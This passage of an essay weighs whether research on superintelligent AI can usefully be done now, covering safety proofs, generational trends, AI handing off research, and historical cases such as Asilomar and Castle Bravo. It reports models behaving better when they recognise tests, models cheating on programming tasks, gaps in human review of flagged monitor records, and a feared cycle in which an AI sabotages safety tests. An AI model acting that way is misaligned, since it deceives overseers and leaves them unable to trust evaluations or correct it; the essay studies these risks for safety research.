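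Their main argument for impossibility starts from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. A method that proved a system safe would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could apply the method to itself. It would then be certain of its decision before weighing the reasons, which contradicts the premise, so no such method can exist.

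At most, this rules out certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people can often predict their own decisions with high probability, such as not having ice cream for dinner, but argue that with so much at stake, a prediction should come with a provable margin of error, which nobody knows how to provide. They also cite a theorem from control theory that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. An overseer that could reliably control a superintelligent system might therefore be just as complex and hard to predict.

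Some guarantees hold even when no one can predict what a system will decide. If a separate program blocks every illegal move, a chess computer will never make one. Engineers could limit a much stronger system in the same way if its job had a short list of permitted outputs. They could not do this for a system that gives open-ended advice, because they can't list all the harmful advice in advance.

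Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are cautious about a related proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who used the halting problem to show that no program can decide for every possible AI whether it is safe. By the same reasoning, no program can decide for every possible program whether it works as a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. Developers need to show that the particular system they build is safe, and the proof does not rule that out.

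### What has carried over so far

Existing models cannot show what happens once AI can overpower people, but they do show how well findings carry over from one generation to the next. Average capability, measured on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, has been fairly predictable a year ahead, though individual abilities have been harder to predict.

In 2022 the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet was wise. Suppose a man accepts a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet was still foolish, but larger models were more likely than smaller ones to approve of it because he had won.

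Researchers at Google then tested a larger model, and performance improved again on more than half of the eleven winning tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 later got the betting questions right. Medium-sized models had probably become good enough to notice whether the man won but not to work out the odds, while larger models could do both. Someone who had studied only small and medium-sized models would have expected larger ones to do worse. In these cases the trend reversed for the better, but a safety measure that improves with size could also reverse.

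Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour fell sharply in tests, but the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved less when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

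Developers who compare generations of models could mistake a better ability to recognise tests for an improvement in safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises no tests, its measured rate is 10 per cent. If its successor recognises 80 per cent of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 0.2 × 10, or 2 per cent. The successor would seem five times safer without having improved. Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests from records of real use, but a more capable model may still notice small differences. Researchers might also lose the ability to detect the problem if models stopped mentioning in their reasoning that they recognised a test.

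Some faults have lasted through several generations of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, regularly cheated on programming tasks, according to a list by Yudkowsky and Soares that Barnett and colleagues quote. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, have also tried to cheat. These cases come from different tasks, so they don't show whether cheating became more or less common. Barnett and colleagues expected the most plausible future risks to resemble faults in existing systems, and they gave this kind of cheating as an example.

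Specific remedies have a weaker record. Retraining KataGo did not protect it from new versions of the same attack, and weak-to-strong training worked much better on some tasks than on others.

Researchers could measure how fast findings go out of date by keeping a fixed set of safety tests secret and running it on every new generation of models. Before each release, one team would forecast the results using only models from the previous generation, and another would use only models from three generations earlier. Forecasts about systems many generations away would deserve some trust if the second team did almost as well as the first, and little if it did much worse. All the data would come from systems that people could still control, so the study could show that findings fail to carry over but could not prove that they would still hold after the change Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

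## What it costs to leave the questions unstudied

If people left research on superintelligent AI to future AI systems, they would depend on answers they might be unable to check, and some of the answers might come too late. Doing the research now may still seem wasteful, because studying weaker systems takes years, the results may not carry over to superintelligent AI, and AI may soon do research better than people can.

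### What people can leave to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against the view that people should work only on alignment now and leave other problems for later. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligent AI will take over and no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people could.

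They accept this reasoning for some work. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today mainly helps patients who need them before then. Manufacturing with atomic precision will probably also come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few experts.

Other problems may arise before the AI that could solve them exists. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power in a country. Nobody else could then use a superintelligent system to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that system.

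Some chances to act also disappear early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and new treaties can take years to negotiate even with very good advice. One kind of deal is possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, and its rival might also prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a promise to share would be very hard to make credible.

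Another worry is the speed of events. If the changes of the century since 1925 had taken ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Most of these examples are political, but some scientific questions can't wait either. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested found better remedies than people did for faults that benchmarks already measure, so it may soon make little sense for people to look for such remedies by hand. But people can't rely on an AI's own claim that it is trustworthy, so they need a way to check its research before they delegate the work to it.

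AI companies are already handing AI research over to AI systems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide this handoff into doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

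People review very little of the AI activity that Anthropic monitors. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read at most one in a million.

The 50 records also provide no evidence about what the monitors miss. Anthropic could check this by having people read a random sample of unflagged records. At 50 a week, reading 3,000 would take more than a year. If the readers found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one record in a thousand was bad. At the current volume, there could still be as many as 50,000 to 100,000 bad records every week.

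Competition puts developers who slow down for more checks at a disadvantage. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so removing the wait would make them about five times as fast.

Pistillo and colleagues fear a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI with bad aims passes them on to its successor or sabotages the tests that would reveal them. Nobody has observed a complete cycle, but the argument for waiting leaves out this possibility because it covers only an AI that takes over and an AI that people can trust. Before either exists, misaligned systems too weak to take over might do much of the research that is supposed to make their successors safe.

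### When early work is worth more

Some of the research that people must do themselves can wait too. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work on threats to humanity's future does the most good. His main reason for delay is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easier. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

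He gives four reasons for doing some work early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one.
- **Self-improvement.** People who learn a skill early, or fix a badly run organisation, benefit for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent persuading others to join could lead to a hundred hours of work later, although a field that grows too fast may lose its focus or collapse.
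- **Serial depth.** Some research has stages that must follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do, so adding people later cannot fully make up for lost time.

Ord thought that early work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as later work. He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

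He concluded that it was better to build the field first and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other scientists. His position is milder than the claim that early findings expire, because he held only that they are likely to be worth less.

The conclusion also depends on how much time is left. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. If superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, the same reasoning now favours specific research over building the field. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there is too little evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the overall mix of work.

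### A worked example

Suppose a question takes five years to answer, in stages that must be done one after another. Superintelligent AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in seven years and otherwise arrives in fifteen. A relevant answer is worth 100 points if it comes before the AI and nothing if it comes later. A team that starts now has a 70 per cent chance of studying something that turns out to be irrelevant. If the team waits four years, it will understand the problem better, and that chance falls to 30 per cent.

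A team that starts now finishes in time in both cases, so the expected value of its work is 0.3 × 100 = 30. A team that waits finishes in year nine, which is in time only if the AI arrives late. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49, so it should wait. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Start now | Wait four years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 49 | Wait |
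| Chance of early arrival is 60%, not 30% | 30 | 28 | Start now, narrowly |
| Chance that work started now is irrelevant is 50%, not 70% | 50 | 49 | Start now, narrowly |
| Research takes 2 years, not 5 | 30 | 70 | Wait |
| Research takes 8 years | 21 | 49 | Wait |
| Research takes 12 years | 21 | 0 | Start now |

If the research takes five years, starting now is better whenever

r₁ / r₂ > 1 − e

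Here r₁ is the chance that research started now proves relevant, r₂ is the chance for research started in four years, and e is the chance of early arrival. With the original numbers, r₁ / r₂ is 0.43, so the answer reverses once e exceeds 57 per cent. If early research were only a tenth as likely to be relevant as later research, in line with Ord's more pessimistic figure, e would have to exceed 90 per cent.

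An early start helps when waiting would make a team miss a date it could otherwise have met, so longer research does not always favour starting early. If the research takes eight years, neither the team that starts now nor the team that waits is ready for an early arrival of superintelligent AI, so the team that starts now loses its advantage. If it takes twelve years, only the team that starts now is ready for a late arrival.

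The example assumes that a team never recovers from a bad choice of question. Suppose instead that a team starts now, can tell within four years whether its work is irrelevant, and if so starts again with the better view. The expected value of starting now is then 30 + 0.7 × 49, or about 64, which is higher than that of waiting. The team may have to fund two projects, but it can greatly reduce the risk of starting early by looking for signs of failure and stopping when it finds them.

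### Four attempts to study a danger in advance

In 1942 some physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off a nuclear chain reaction in the air. Edward Teller asked Emil Konopinski to investigate. Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Bethe and Teller reached the same conclusion in further calculations, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945.

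Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument at Los Alamos in 1946. They concluded, in an abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions could supply. They did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they used values that favoured ignition, and the losses were still at least about 1.6 times the gains. Even so, they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

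This problem was about as well suited to early study as one could expect. The physicists could state the danger precisely, the calculation took less time than building the bomb, and an upper limit was enough to answer the question. By contrast, nobody can yet write an equation for whether a superintelligent system would turn against people.

Los Alamos was much less successful with the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 5 megatons and got about 15. John Clark's mailing-list post *Re* (2001) gives similar figures. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and left neutrons free to cause further reactions.

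An earlier large test, in 1952, had used liquid deuterium as its main fuel, so it could not reveal the mistake about lithium. Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited islands and made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and one of them died later that year.

For the atmosphere, the physicists calculated an upper limit that would hold even if some of their numbers were wrong, but for Bravo they made a best estimate that left out an important reaction. A more precise version of the Bravo calculation would have been just as wrong, but an experiment on how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons could have exposed the error. Similarly, researchers who study superintelligent AI could list the assumptions their conclusions depend on and start by testing the ones that are easiest to check, including those that seem obviously true.

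The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 did not know how dangerous their work was. The year before, a group led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At Asilomar, about 140 people, mostly scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the suspected risk. For some experiments, they wanted bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence suggested the risks were lower than feared.

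The pause therefore delayed some research that was probably safe, but the scientists could not have known that beforehand, and the delay was short. Pausing was also easier for them than it would be for AI developers, because few laboratories could do the experiments, much of the money was public, and nobody expected a lead of a few months to decide who would dominate an industry.

MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, did early research that its own leaders judged unsuccessful. In 2017 it began looking for a new technical basis for AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's parameters that companies use to train today's leading models. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main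 work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

This looks like what Ord warned about. Companies later built powerful AI with the technology the project had tried to avoid, so even if the project had succeeded, it might have had little effect unless those companies switched technologies. But Soares did not conclude that the work should have waited. He thought the field had a deadline and his project was moving too slowly to meet it, which was a reason to try something else.

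MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million on all its work in 2020. The verdict of failure covers only the work that began in 2017. MIRI also published other research in 2020, including a mathematical framework for describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. MIRI kept most of the failed project private, so other researchers could learn little about which ideas not to try again.

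Four well-known cases cannot show how often early research succeeds, but they suggest that it helps researchers to have a question they can state exactly and to find out early when they are on the wrong track.

### How hard future technologies are to build

Some forecasters expect superintelligent AI to invent extraordinary technologies very quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching experiments, thinks a population of superhuman agents could take only a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Whether they could depends on how capable the agents are and how hard the technologies are to develop. Researchers have studied the first question, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody is working on the second.

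The institute proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it exactly, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State what the AI can do. Each AI worker might match a good remote employee and need a single H100, a common AI chip, to run.
3. Estimate how long a given number of these workers would need, or what resources they would use.

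Repeating the estimate with faster or more numerous workers would show which assumptions matter. Ten times as many AI engineers might finish a design much sooner, but they might not shorten the whole project much if most of the time goes into building and testing prototypes.

Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis of this kind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. The exact number of weeks matters a great deal, because a system that doubled every four weeks would grow about 8,000-fold in a year, compared with about twentyfold if it doubled every twelve.

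People have sometimes worked out what a technology could do long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel but gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay radio and television almost everywhere on Earth, about 19 years before it was possible. Epoch AI, which chose these examples, admits that it picked successes and that a list including the failures might look far worse. Its method is also more modest than most forecasting, because it is used to show that a technology is possible with certain resources, not to predict when anyone will have them.

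Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligent system by suggesting that researchers can start with a weaker assumption, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these AIs could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, that would establish less, because smarter AIs might find a method that no expert had considered. But it would show that Cotra's forecast depends on more than a very large number of expert-level AIs, and her critics could then ask what else the AIs would have to be able to do.

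Research like this should be less prone to nearsightedness than MIRI's project because it does not depend on how engineers build the AI, but researchers could still spend years on a technology that turns out not to matter.

Epoch AI gives no headcount to support "almost nobody", though it says only a few people did the influential analyses of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Any count would depend on who was included. Someone who makes today's chatbots refuse dangerous requests works on AI safety, but may spend no time studying what a superintelligent system could do.

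### What developers and researchers want studied

In OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this needs more technical work. It also thought that experiments on safety could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to AI that can improve itself. Its five recommendations were for:

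- shared safety standards and research among the leading laboratories
- public oversight that matches what AI can do
- a network of defences like the one that grew up around cybersecurity
- regular measurement of AI's effects
- wide access to AI for individuals

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. It also wrote that it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. Within a year, it announced that its own agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. If a leading developer can underestimate the next year of progress, people who plan to wait until the need for research is clear may start too late.

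By the summer of 2026, many employees of AI companies wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement says the world currently lacks both the technical and governance tools to do this (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) found the statement's language careful and slightly vague.

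The employees wanted it to be possible to slow down if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed among themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was one of the signatories. Even people who oppose slowing down now could support making this possible, because each company is reluctant to slow down alone. An agreement would achieve little unless each side could check that the others were keeping to it, and methods for checking could take years to develop.

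*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast AI could improve itself. Chan and Winter's colleagues on the paper include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on the returns to research effort, r. In a simple model, doubling all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2ʳ.

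Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, progress slows because the growing workforce doesn't make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

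This is the kind of growth that Thorstad thought needed very strong evidence. Chan and colleagues call theirs preliminary and describe what researchers still need to find out about each obstacle:

| Possible obstacle | Evidence so far | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas become harder to find | Estimates of r above 1, with a lot of uncertainty | The value of r, using data on what companies spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
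| Experiments need computing power | Limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs | Whether they must, or whether small experiments are informative enough |
| Training needs data | The supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028 | How many subjects AI can learn by testing its own attempts, as it does in mathematics and programming |
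| Some tasks resist automation | In theory, progress could still accelerate if automation spreads fast enough | Which tasks these are and how much they would slow progress |
| Some steps take time | A large training run can take three months or more | How far developers can get by improving an existing model instead |

Researchers don't need a superintelligent system to answer most of these questions. For example, they could have companies repeat the same research project with different amounts of computing power and see how much the results suffer when there is less of it. But much of the necessary data is private, and the companies that hold it include those where Pachocki and Clark work. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report such data to governments and outside auditors.

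Pistillo and colleagues make a similar proposal, with more emphasis on how much reviewing and decision-making companies have handed to AI. They want a US government centre for AI standards to draw up a common set of measures, because each company now publishes different figures, and does so when it chooses.

Governments would also have to decide in advance what to do when the figures reached a certain level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent measures something slightly different and comes from a single company, but it was below 1 per cent six months earlier. Once the figure passes half, companies and governments that want to continue will have a reason to argue for a higher threshold.
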